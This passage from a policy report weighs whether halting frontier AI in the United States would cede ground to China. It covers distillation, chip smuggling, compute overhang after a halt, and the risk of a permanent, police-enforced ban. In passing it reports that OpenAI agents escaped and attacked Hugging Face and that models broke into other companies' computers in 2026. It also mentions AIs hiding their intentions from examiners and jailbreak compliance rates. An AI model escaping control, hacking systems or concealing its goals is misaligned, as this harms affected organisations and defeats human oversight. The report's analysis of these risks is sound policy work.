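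The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern used citation records in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) to estimate how much American scientists would have published without the restriction. Actual output was 35 to 40 percent lower. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. The later recovery came from scientists at elite institutions and from Americans who worked with partners abroad.

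This supports part of the accelerationists' argument. Scientists looked for ways around the limit, and those with the best resources and foreign contacts found them. But the limit also reduced research in the United States for about two years, even though it applied only to funding.

Frontier AI is probably harder to move than stem-cell work, because a developer needs a huge number of advanced chips as well as skilled people. The people could still leave. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, after adjusting for the cost of living. A long halt might end those salaries. It would also leave American chips idle, and their owners would want to rent them out.

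### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. Since 2023, every model at the top of that index has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

Other estimates differ widely. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that the performance gap "has effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March. But a small difference in scores can take months to make up, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best Chinese open-weight models match closed frontier models released four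 to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier for most of 2025. The trend may have reversed by November 2026. Tom's Hardware puts the recent gap at three to six months but says it could grow to nine, because Chinese developers have lost access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models.

All of these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach where the leader is now, which is what matters for a halt and can only be forecast. A follower that is seven months behind might need much longer than seven months to catch up if it has been relying on the leader's help.

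ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tried to estimate that help in December 2026. It starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. That should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past. IFP thinks Chinese developers recover about six and a half of those months by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That leaves a gap close to the seven months Epoch observes.

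80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips. This fits a simple rule in which each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time:

lead in months = 13 × log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(16)

A ratio of 16 gives 13 months, and a ratio of 4 gives half that. The rule fits IFP's figures only roughly, but it is useful for comparing estimates and policies.

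For instance, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China only three to six months behind and America's computing power at five times China's, far below IFP's ratio of 16. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis with a similar ratio, in which the United States controls about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 percent. These are national totals, while IFP compares the leading laboratories. Under the rule, a ratio of five gives a lead of about seven and a half months, or just under four if distillation recovers half. So the two groups may disagree more about which chips to count than about how AI works. National totals would matter more if Beijing took chips from many companies and gave them to one project.

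### What a follower gets from the leader

ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting" to "distillation", because followers learn from the leader in many ways. A cyclist drafts by riding close behind another, where there is less wind and keeping up takes less effort. In AI, a follower can wait to see which methods work and skip the failed experiments. It can buy training data and practice environments months after frontier companies did, at a much lower price. It can also read published research, pick up gossip or steal secrets.

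Distillation has probably become more valuable as training has changed. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Reinforcement learning is slow because the model has to find solutions by trial and error, but a follower can train on the solutions it finds. In one study, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

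Chinese developers almost certainly do this with American models. Anthropic says five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Some of the evidence comes from China. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a test in which researchers led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its creator.

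How much distillation helps is less certain. Epoch AI compared several experiments and tentatively concluded that it lets a company reach broadly similar performance with several times less computing power. The reduction was enormous on one mathematics test and much smaller on hard science questions, which suggests that distillation works best for narrow skills. Distilled models may also be tuned to popular tests and do worse elsewhere.

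Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, is more skeptical. He works at an AI company that uses distillation itself, and says the copied data mostly give a model a starting point. He says the big improvements come later, when the developer runs its own reinforcement learning on tasks with answers a computer can check. He thinks Chinese companies could pay human experts for the starting data instead, but copying is cheaper. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also finds that the campaigns Anthropic exposed likely had a very mixed effect. If the skeptics are right, Chinese developers depend less on America than one would infer from IFP's numbers, and slowing the leader would slow them less.

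Some Chinese executives worry about the dependence. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade its AI division to distill other companies' models. A Chinese newspaper paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly allow ByteDance to get ahead. The article also cites a source familiar with DeepSeek, who said the company might be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not appeared. On that account, followers also learn from the leader's success what is worth building.

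### Slowing the leader

ChinaTalk considers two ways to slow American AI. One limits what companies put into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. The other lets companies keep building but makes them test each model for longer before releasing it.

A limit on computing power reduces the lead by less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. The table shows the earlier rule applied to a one-time cut in computing power by the American laboratories, assuming that drafting always recovers half the lead.

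| Computing power given up | Remaining ratio to China | Lead from computing power alone | Lead after drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| A quarter | 12 | 11.7 months | 5.8 months |
| Half | 8 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Three quarters | 4 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |

If drafting were instead worth a fixed six and a half months, the lead in the last row would be zero. The benefit more plausibly shrinks with the gap, because a follower has less to copy from a leader who is only slightly ahead. ChinaTalk similarly concludes, without this calculation, that limits on inputs would remove a sizeable part of the lead but probably not all of it.

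The table describes a cut after which both sides keep adding computing power. Under a permanent cap, American computing power stays fixed. By the same rule, the American lead from computing power then shrinks by about three months each time Chinese developers double theirs, and disappears after four doublings.

The effect of limits on automated research is harder to estimate. Epoch AI expects companies with more chips to run more of the best AI systems as researchers, which could widen their lead even if the ratio of chips stays the same. A ban on automated research would give up that future advantage, which could soon matter more than the computing power in the table.

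A release delay would leave Chinese companies with fewer new American models to learn from. Suppose drafting, or learning from those models, is worth six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six. Chinese companies would then go without about six months of new models. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap, which includes unreleased American models, would probably hold and might grow. The public gap could still narrow for a while, because Chinese developers would keep learning from models that are already out.

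A release delay preserves the US lead because frontier development continues at full speed. It can prevent misuse by customers and give testers more time. It offers much less protection against a model that escapes during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. So the policy that least weakens the United States in competition with China also leaves some of the worst dangers in place.

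A complete halt would reduce the American lead the most. On ChinaTalk's figures, a Chinese developer might catch up with today's released American models in about seven months by copying them. It would then have no newer American models to copy. Without copying, China would be 13 or 14 months behind, so it might take that long to pass the American frontier as it stood at the halt. Either number could be wrong by a lot. Progress could be faster if a Chinese company copied an American model's coding ability and built on it with its own reinforcement learning. It could also be slower, because IFP's 13-month figure comes from a period when American discoveries were helping everyone.

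Attempts to stop distillation make this harder to predict. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says outside testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to less than 1 percent. But ChinaTalk notes that customers can still see the actions a model takes when it writes code on their computers, and Chinese developers can train on those actions. Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

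If the defenses do hold, the American lead should grow. Saif Khan, an analyst in Washington, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. But a follower that has learned to manage without the leader also no longer slows down when the leader does, so each month of delay reduces the lead by closer to a full month. Advocates of slowing therefore cannot claim the full benefit of both a larger lead and a follower that slows down with the leader.

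### What do safety rules cost?

Many safety rules barely reduce the lead. Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds up the cost of the bills then being discussed. They mostly asked companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether a model could help cause mass casualties. Alexander guessed that the testing would cost $25 million, compared with at least $25 billion to train a future flagship model. People who worked at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would make the real cost about ten times higher, or 1 percent of the cost of training. He allowed another 1 percent for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

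A developer that had ten times China's computing power would then have about 9.8 times as much. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years, so by his figures the rules would shorten the lead by less than a week.

This is a strong argument against opposing every safety rule for the sake of competing with China. It does not show that a halt would sacrifice little of the lead, and Alexander does not claim that it does. He notes that most people who want a pause want China to join it, and he accepts that stricter rules could matter once China solves its chip shortage, perhaps in the 2030s. Some of the safeguards companies adopted in 2026 also added far more overhead than he expected. If the 20 percent overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring applied to all of the company's work, it would shorten the lead by nearly a month under the rule above.

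Alexander compares these losses with the effects of chip exports, using IFP's projections for 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much computing power as China that year. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10. If the government also allowed large sales of advanced chips to China, it would fall to about 1.7. If these ratios lasted long enough to apply to each country's total computing power, they would give America leads of roughly 16, 11 and two and a half months, respectively. Export policy could therefore determine whether America has time for a slowdown.

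Enforcing chip controls sometimes works. 80,000 Hours reports that about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027, and that renting chips in foreign data centers is the main way China gets access to them. After Malaysia, under pressure from Washington, began to require permits for exporting AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. According to Tom's Hardware, tighter American rules on rental have since left data centers in the region with unused capacity, and the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases.

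However, American officials may never decide that the lead is long enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that better benchmark results don't relieve the fear of falling behind, because impressive Chinese achievements in other areas sustain it, even though many of them do little for frontier AI. Her account suggests that trying to "get ahead first" could postpone a slowdown indefinitely. The strategy would also defeat its own purpose if the United States got ahead by speeding up the automated research that the slowdown was meant to control.

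### Would China keep going?

Beijing has given no sign that it would stop because America did. Two days after Amodei published his call for pacing in September, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, reports this statement and the view of the Chinese telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua that American companies want everyone else to slow down while they keep running. Amodei invited this reading by also asking for tighter controls on chip sales to China in the same essay.

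Refusing to slow down is different from racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race, and that American attempts to win could provoke it into doing so. Alexander similarly thinks China plans to stay a year or two behind on models, catch up on chips over about a decade, and win by using AI in factories, robots and weapons. On the CFR podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin goes further and rejects the idea that China would carry on and win if America slowed down.

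These are outsiders' readings of a secretive government, and a plan to follow American developers could change if those developers halted. Chinese companies also have their own ambitions. In June a co-founder of Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, predicted that China would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Mythos is so good at finding flaws in software that Anthropic first released it only to selected partners. If the United States halted, Chinese developers would probably continue as fast as their chips allowed while the Chinese government considered whether the opportunity was worth a larger effort.

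### Are Chinese developers less careful?

Chinese companies do worse than American ones on the available measures of safety practice. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. It also cites a test by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models.

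Anthropic competes with these companies and wants stricter controls on them, so it has a reason to choose unflattering examples. The government test is still hard to dismiss, and open weights make the problem worse. Once anyone can download a model, users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* says that about 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones.

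This evidence mostly concerns misuse, though. It shows how easily a person can get harmful help from a model, but is little help in judging how well a developer would control a system that pursued its own goals. American companies publish more about that danger, but the models that broke into other companies' computers in 2026 were also American. Nobody has compared how American and Chinese laboratories would handle the same highly capable system, because Chinese laboratories have not yet had one.

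Chinese law is stricter than the phrase "less careful" suggests. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The United States had no comparable federal requirement. However, the Chinese rules focus largely on what a chatbot may say, and they exempt research on models that are not offered to the public. A company could therefore develop a dangerous model in its laboratory without breaking them.

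Chinese officials worry about AI. In a statement discussed on Sinocism's podcast *Sharp China*, the head of the Ministry of State Security raised concerns that included political security and data. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says that Beijing takes AI risk seriously and is planning much more regulation, but rejects the premise that Chinese progress is itself the problem. She thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open-weight models. Based on China's early response to COVID-19, she expects that the country would then close itself off and not share what had happened. The Chinese government can order every company to stop, so it could become very careful after such an incident, but other countries might learn nothing from it.

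Whether a halt backfires depends on how risky a rival's system would be and how likely the rival is to build it. Suppose the leader's next system carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and there is a 50 percent chance that a rival builds an equivalent if the leader stops. The halt then lowers the risk only if the rival's version carries a risk below 20 percent. If the rival is certain to build it, the halt does harm when that risk is above 10 percent, ignoring the value of the time gained.

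Even this simple comparison overstates the case for carrying on. If the leader does not stop, the rival will probably build its own version a few months later anyway, and the world runs both risks. Staying ahead reduces the danger only if the leader can use those months well, such as by finishing safety research that the rival then copies or by using its own system to defend against the rival's. Anthropic adds that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models sooner and would make governments reluctant to regulate. That is a good reason to keep some lead, but it is also a reason not to use the whole lead to go faster.

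### Hidden projects

A treaty or a law could stop every known developer and still leave secret ones. A project that has to hide cannot invite outside evaluators or publish its failures, so it would probably be less careful than an open one. Whether a secret project could take the lead depends on how close it could get to the frontier.

At present, a less careful developer would need too much hardware to take the lead with smuggled chips. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to have individual data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of chips. One smuggling network described by 80,000 Hours moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, less than 2 percent of the price of one such data center.

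However, the chips moved by many smuggling networks add up. If smuggling cuts America's advantage in new computing power from 31 times to 10, as in IFP's projection, smuggled chips must make up about two-thirds of the computing power China adds in a year. The American agency responsible for stopping smuggling has about $50 million a year for its work on chips, according to Alexander. A halt would need much better enforcement.

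Developers can also work outside their own government's view. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had legally rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. Under a halt, inspectors would have to know who was using each large data center and for what, including in countries that had not agreed to the halt.

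The tools for verifying a halt are not ready. IFP's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that the United States build a fully verifiable data center, fund research on verification, and have its intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their cooperation. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Of two data centers that look identical, one might be used to answer customers' questions and the other to train a new model.

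Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei concludes from this that an agreement with an authoritarian government would need either strong verification or a scope so narrow that a cheater could not gain an existential military advantage. Tests for a few acute dangers might qualify. A broad limit on the speed of AI development would be much harder, because the reward for breaking it could be enormous.

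In the first year or two of a halt, someone with a few thousand smuggled chips could probably train only models far weaker than those that already existed. Later, if chips improved and developers found the more compute-efficient training methods that Antra expects, a secret project would have less hardware to hide.

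## What happens when a halt ends, or if it never ends?

Even if every developer obeys a halt, its opponents see a danger both in ending it and in continuing it forever. When it ends, developers may use everything that has built up in the meantime and advance faster than anyone can follow. If it never ends, the world may get a permanent ban and a government powerful enough to enforce it.

### What builds up during a halt

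The overhang grows while developers train no larger models, because chip-makers keep designing faster chips and companies keep buying them to run the models they already have. Researchers also find training methods that need less computing power, and people who use existing models leave records of their questions and corrections, which developers can train on later.

As a rough illustration, suppose computing power keeps doubling every six months during a two-year halt. After four doublings, developers restart with 16 times as much. Research speeds up by less than that, because people still have to think of experiments and make sense of the results. If its speed grows with the square root of computing power, research restarts four times as fast as when it stopped.

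Without a halt, research would also have been four times as fast by then. But developers would have reached that speed gradually, and would have built two years' worth of intermediate models along the way. After a halt, they rush through the same progress. Under these assumptions research speed normally doubles every year, so the time needed to catch up, s, in years, solves

restart speed × (2^s − 1) = 2² − 1

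The table shows what happens at three rates of growth during the halt. In each case, computing power doubles every six months after the halt ends.

| Computing power during the halt | Computing power at restart | Research speed at restart | Time to make up the missed progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 16 times | 4 times | about 10 months |
| Doubles every year | 4 times | 2 times | about 16 months |
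| Stays the same | 1 | 1 | 24 months |

Even in the first row, dangerous AI arrives about ten months later than it would have without a halt, but researchers lose time with the strongest models. Suppose a new kind of failure appears halfway through the missed progress and becomes dangerous at the end of it. Researchers would have about four months to fix it after the halt, compared with about eight if there had been no halt.

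*Cruxes for overhang* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, explains why those months matter so much. Time is more useful to safety researchers when they have powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what a dangerous one looks like. Governments and auditors also prepare better when progress is smooth. The two years of the halt are still useful, but research on current models cannot fully replace practice with their successors.

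Chips run models as well as train them, so a larger stock of chips also means that more copies of a new model can run on its first day. A commenter on the AI Impacts article guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train and about 8 to run. On those figures, the chips that trained the model could run 1,250 copies of it, and sixteen times as many chips could run 20,000.

### Would the chips be there?

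Doubling every six months is close to the recent trend. The computing power used to train notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year, but most of that growth comes from spending more money. Barnett (2023) notes in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, a fixed budget buys only 1.6 to 2 times as much computation after a two-year halt. The rest of the sixteenfold increase depends on companies buying far more chips each year, which they may not do if they cannot train larger models.

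Recent chips may improve faster than the long-run average. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* calculated that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause. The calculation assumes that a new generation of chips arrives every year and is four times as good as the last, as in one recent step between two graphics cards. At Barnett's rate, the same money would buy less than three times as much computing power as before the pause.

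Demand for chips depends on what the halt covers. AI is one of the largest markets for advanced chips, so a ban that made AI unprofitable would slow chip development too. But most proposals let companies keep selling existing models, which need chips to run. A halt that stops only the largest training runs would therefore leave much of the overhang in place.

Developers might also be unable to use all the new chips at once. They learn from each large training run how to do the next, so a company that skips several sizes of run will probably waste some of its computing power. New models also bring in revenue, investors and skilled staff, and help with research. A halt interrupts all of these, so AI Impacts thinks a full catch-up is unlikely.

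### Have other technologies jumped?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searches several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, followed by a pause with an outside cause, and then a rapid return to the trend because some important input had kept improving. No graph fully matched this pattern.

The land speed record came closest. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work, and rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, jet engines kept improving because air forces wanted them. Once private buyers could get these engines, drivers put them in cars, and the record rose extremely fast for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend.

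Other cases looked similar but had different causes. Fiber-optic cables paused and then caught up completely because one generation of cable needed three technical changes to work together. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that brewing had suddenly become much cheaper, though the author found no good data on costs. In the discussion under the study's LessWrong copy, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, the author accepts that something similar might have happened to the US Navy between the world wars. It did not happen to the other great powers' navies, and the author kept the original conclusion.

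Nuclear power is a useful comparison because many people want to relax its regulation. They hope this would cut construction costs by a factor of ten, back to the level of the 1960s, but they do not expect costs to fall to where they would be now if the 1960s trend had continued.

This is good evidence that a jump is not automatic. It is weaker evidence of how large a jump in AI could be, because very few of these technologies went through a pause that ended completely while a crucial input kept improving for other customers. The land speed record went through such a pause and then jumped. AI Impacts still considers overhang plausible, but expects progress to resume at a similar or slower rate.

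One of its explanations is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. When a ban is due to expire, the people who won it are still there, and the industry that opposes it has become poorer. If jumps are rare because bans rarely end, this history is a reason to worry less about overhang but more about a halt becoming permanent.

### How far can algorithms advance on small computers?

A halt on large training runs does not stop people from inventing better training methods. According to an influential estimate, such methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If researchers could keep up this rate using small models, a limit on computing power would soon do little to hold back AI capabilities.

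Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that they probably could not. The researchers trained small language models and removed recent improvements to see how much each had contributed. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than ten times more efficient. Including others from published research, they estimated a total gain of less than 100 times for small models.

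Most of the remaining gain came from methods that work better at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, contributed the most. It replaced an older design called the LSTM, which needed about 8 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much at the scale of leading models in 2017. Their own models had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

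A hundredfold gain in training efficiency over 11 years is about 1.5 times a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, uses a more common estimate of 3 times a year. Over a two-year halt, training would become 2.3 times as efficient at the slower rate and 9 times as efficient at the faster one. With sixteen times as many chips, that would be like having 37 or 144 times the original computing power.

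The slower rate is reassuring during a halt because a small secret project would gain less from new methods. It is less reassuring once the halt ends. A method that looked only slightly better on small models might prove far better on large ones, as the transformer did, and nobody could have tested this during the halt. AI agents that do research may also find methods faster than people did between 2012 and 2023.

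### Lifting a halt in steps

Regulators can reduce a jump by raising the limit gradually. In the two-year example, suppose regulators first allow developers only as much computing power as they had before the halt, then let that amount double every three months. Developers would need two years to bring all their chips back into use. They would make up the missed progress in about 17 months, compared with 10 months if the limit were removed all at once.

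Lifting a halt slowly works only if governments control the timing. A court could strike down the law, a new government could repeal it, or news of a foreign breakthrough could cause a panic. In the 2023 debate, Belrose predicted that countries outside a pause would start to catch up, and that the political pressure would make it hard to lift the pause slowly. A limit that rises on a published schedule from the start would leave politicians with less to decide in a crisis, though they could still abandon the schedule.

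### Temporary bans that last

Barnett divides past moratoria into those that governments soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. The pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research ended within a few years, as did a partial American pause on genetic screening. But the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a 1963 treaty that is still in force, and many countries still forbid human cloning and heritable changes to human genes.

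The pause in nuclear testing ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed its tests. Governments then had to negotiate a new agreement, and countries could still test underground. Even so, the pause helped establish the idea that nuclear tests were unacceptable, and a halt to AI development could have a similar effect.

Barnett describes three ways to get an indefinite halt. Governments could openly pass a permanent ban, like the one Casar and Sanders proposed. They could keep extending a temporary halt. Germany, for example, suspended nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a plan to close all its reactors. Or regulators could set standards so strict that hardly anyone meets them. Building nuclear plants remained legal in the United States, but nuclear capacity has stayed nearly flat since 1990.

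In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of a lasting halt, by which he meant legal restrictions with no fixed end date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He thought a temporary halt would probably continue by default if companies had to prove that their systems were safe, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. The overhang gives politicians another reason to extend the halt, since the jump in AI capabilities they fear when it ends grows with every year of delay.

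*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) suggests that ordinary procrastination could also keep a halt from ending. Leaders might decide each year that next year would be a better time to restart AI development, like a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps waiting another minute. Competition would normally force a decision, but a single international body would have no competitors.

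A permanent halt would leave the world exposed to other dangers. In the Astral Codex Ten survey, Scott Alexander guesses that AI has about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world, but that without it there is a more than 50 percent chance that within a century people will be dead or their societies will be in severe decline. He worries most about engineered pandemics. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the second includes declines from which societies could recover. He also expects these other dangers to take generations to become critical, so they count much more against a permanent halt than against a ten-year one.

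### Does a lasting halt need a police state?

Belrose and Barnett both argue that a global halt could lead to tyranny. That outcome counts under this report's measure of safety, because a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be a catastrophe even if everyone survived.

Barnett compares breaking an AI halt to becoming a tax haven. Most governments would like to eliminate tax havens, but they have failed because a small country can get rich by becoming one. A country that broke a halt might gain far more. He thinks only very strong global coordination, and probably a world government, could keep countries from breaking a halt for long. Creating such a government might require war against countries that refused to join.

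Cheaper technology would then make enforcement more intrusive. Barnett estimates that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Even if a worldwide ban on making chips raised their price by 1,000 percent, about a decade of normal hardware progress could cancel the increase. Better algorithms would lower the cost further, and people can develop them with small computers and published papers. Stopping that research would mean policing what most countries regard as free speech. Barnett concludes that a halt of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, whose effects on politics and culture could outlast the halt.

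Several people in the debate thought governments would give up the halt long before that. Alexander writes that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't keep them, and he expects public support for an AI ban to disappear once it interferes with people's laptops. Barnett replied to a similar objection that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states were enormously powerful in the last century. These facts show that tyranny is possible, but not that a treaty would cause it. If Alexander is right, the halt is more likely to collapse and release the overhang than to lead to tyranny.

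Barnett also overstates how much the danger depends on a halt. If anyone could one day train a catastrophic AI on a cheap computer, a world that had never halted would face the same problem. That world would have better AI for defense, but nobody knows whether that would be enough. Scher and colleagues expect at least some new weapons to be much easier to use than to defend against.

A halt by one government carries a more immediate risk to democracy. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would push AI development into the military, where the public sees less of it. A small group of officials might then control the only advanced AI in the country, which would make a coup easier. An international agreement that covered military projects would reduce this risk.

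### Inspecting only large clusters

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is meant to stop dangerous development without inspecting everyone's computer. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without permission. Owners could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, together they would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years.

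Under these limits, nobody could legally train another model with as much compute as DeepSeek's R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 operations. But most people would never be inspected, since the rules would mainly affect the owners of large data centers.

How long a halt could work depends on how quickly algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a training run at the lower limit could match what a run at the upper limit achieves today after about four years. At the slower rate that Gundlach and colleagues found in small models, this would take at least eleven years. Scher and colleagues accept that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if research continued, and that monitoring those computers would be wrong. They would therefore restrict the research as well, using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to watch the thousands or tens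 of thousands of people able to do it.

This concedes part of Barnett's argument. A lasting halt would need limits on what some scientists may study and publish, though these would be far less invasive than the cameras around everyone's neck that Bostrom once imagined as an extreme form of surveillance. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict nuclear research, and that uncontrolled AI development carries a greater risk of tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. Scher and colleagues propose to limit abuse through shared control, narrow legal powers and transparency. However, their agreement would start with an executive council of only the United States and China, so other countries would have to trust both.

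### Writing the end into the rules

An expiry date is the simplest protection against a permanent halt, because the halt would end unless legislators voted to extend it. But reaching that date would not mean AI had become safe, and if the halt ended completely on a known day, developers could prepare in advance for the largest possible jump. An expiry date works better when combined with a limit that rises in steps.

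Governments could also publish the conditions for ending the halt in advance. Scher and colleagues suggest four:

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with proper caution.

They add that leaders may also want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and international instability first. Tens of thousands of people have signed an October 2025 statement with a similar test. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.

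None of these conditions is precise enough to settle a dispute, because they don't specify how many experts must agree or which problems researchers must solve. Bostrom thinks allowing development once it meets a safety standard might be better in theory than a ban, but that sensible standards would be hard to specify. Each condition about society also makes a permanent halt more likely, because unemployment and concentrated power may never go away. Governments that want a temporary halt would do better to limit the conditions to catastrophic risk, name who decides whether developers have met them, and require a regular vote on whether to continue.

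Bostrom compares different kinds of halt and finds that none removes every danger. A pause by the leading company ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government can hold a pause for longer, but may keep it too long. A well-enforced global ban leaves nowhere for development to continue, so it gives the best protection against less careful rivals and has the highest risk of becoming permanent. He also thinks officials who adopt a moratorium for practical reasons can lift it more easily than a mass movement that has taught people to regard superintelligence as shameful.

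### The case for waiting decades

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. Governments can end a long halt early if they solve alignment, but if they prepare only for a short one and alignment is still unsolved when it ends, they may have to negotiate a new treaty just as development restarts.

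They also reject the idea that AI could quickly do the missing alignment research, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to use. Their agreement would stop development before AI could automate AI research. After that point, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones. Stopping that early was easier to propose in 2025. By late 2026, Amodei was citing the automation of AI research as a reason for pacing, so a halt now might have to limit the use of some existing models.

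By the earlier estimate of the risk from delay, a 30-year halt adds about 3 percentage points of risk if other dangers amount to 0.1 percent a year, and about 26 points if they amount to 1 percent. Safety work during the halt would have to remove at least that much risk. Barnett cites an old calculation by Bostrom in which reducing risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of over ten million years. Bostrom's calculation cannot hold under a steady background risk of this size, because humanity would almost certainly not survive the wait.

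Barnett would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023, however, he found the arguments for such a catastrophe abstract and unsupported by the behavior of real systems. The attack on Hugging Face has since weakened that objection, but it did not show that AI agents would try to take over the world.

### Which objections apply to pacing?

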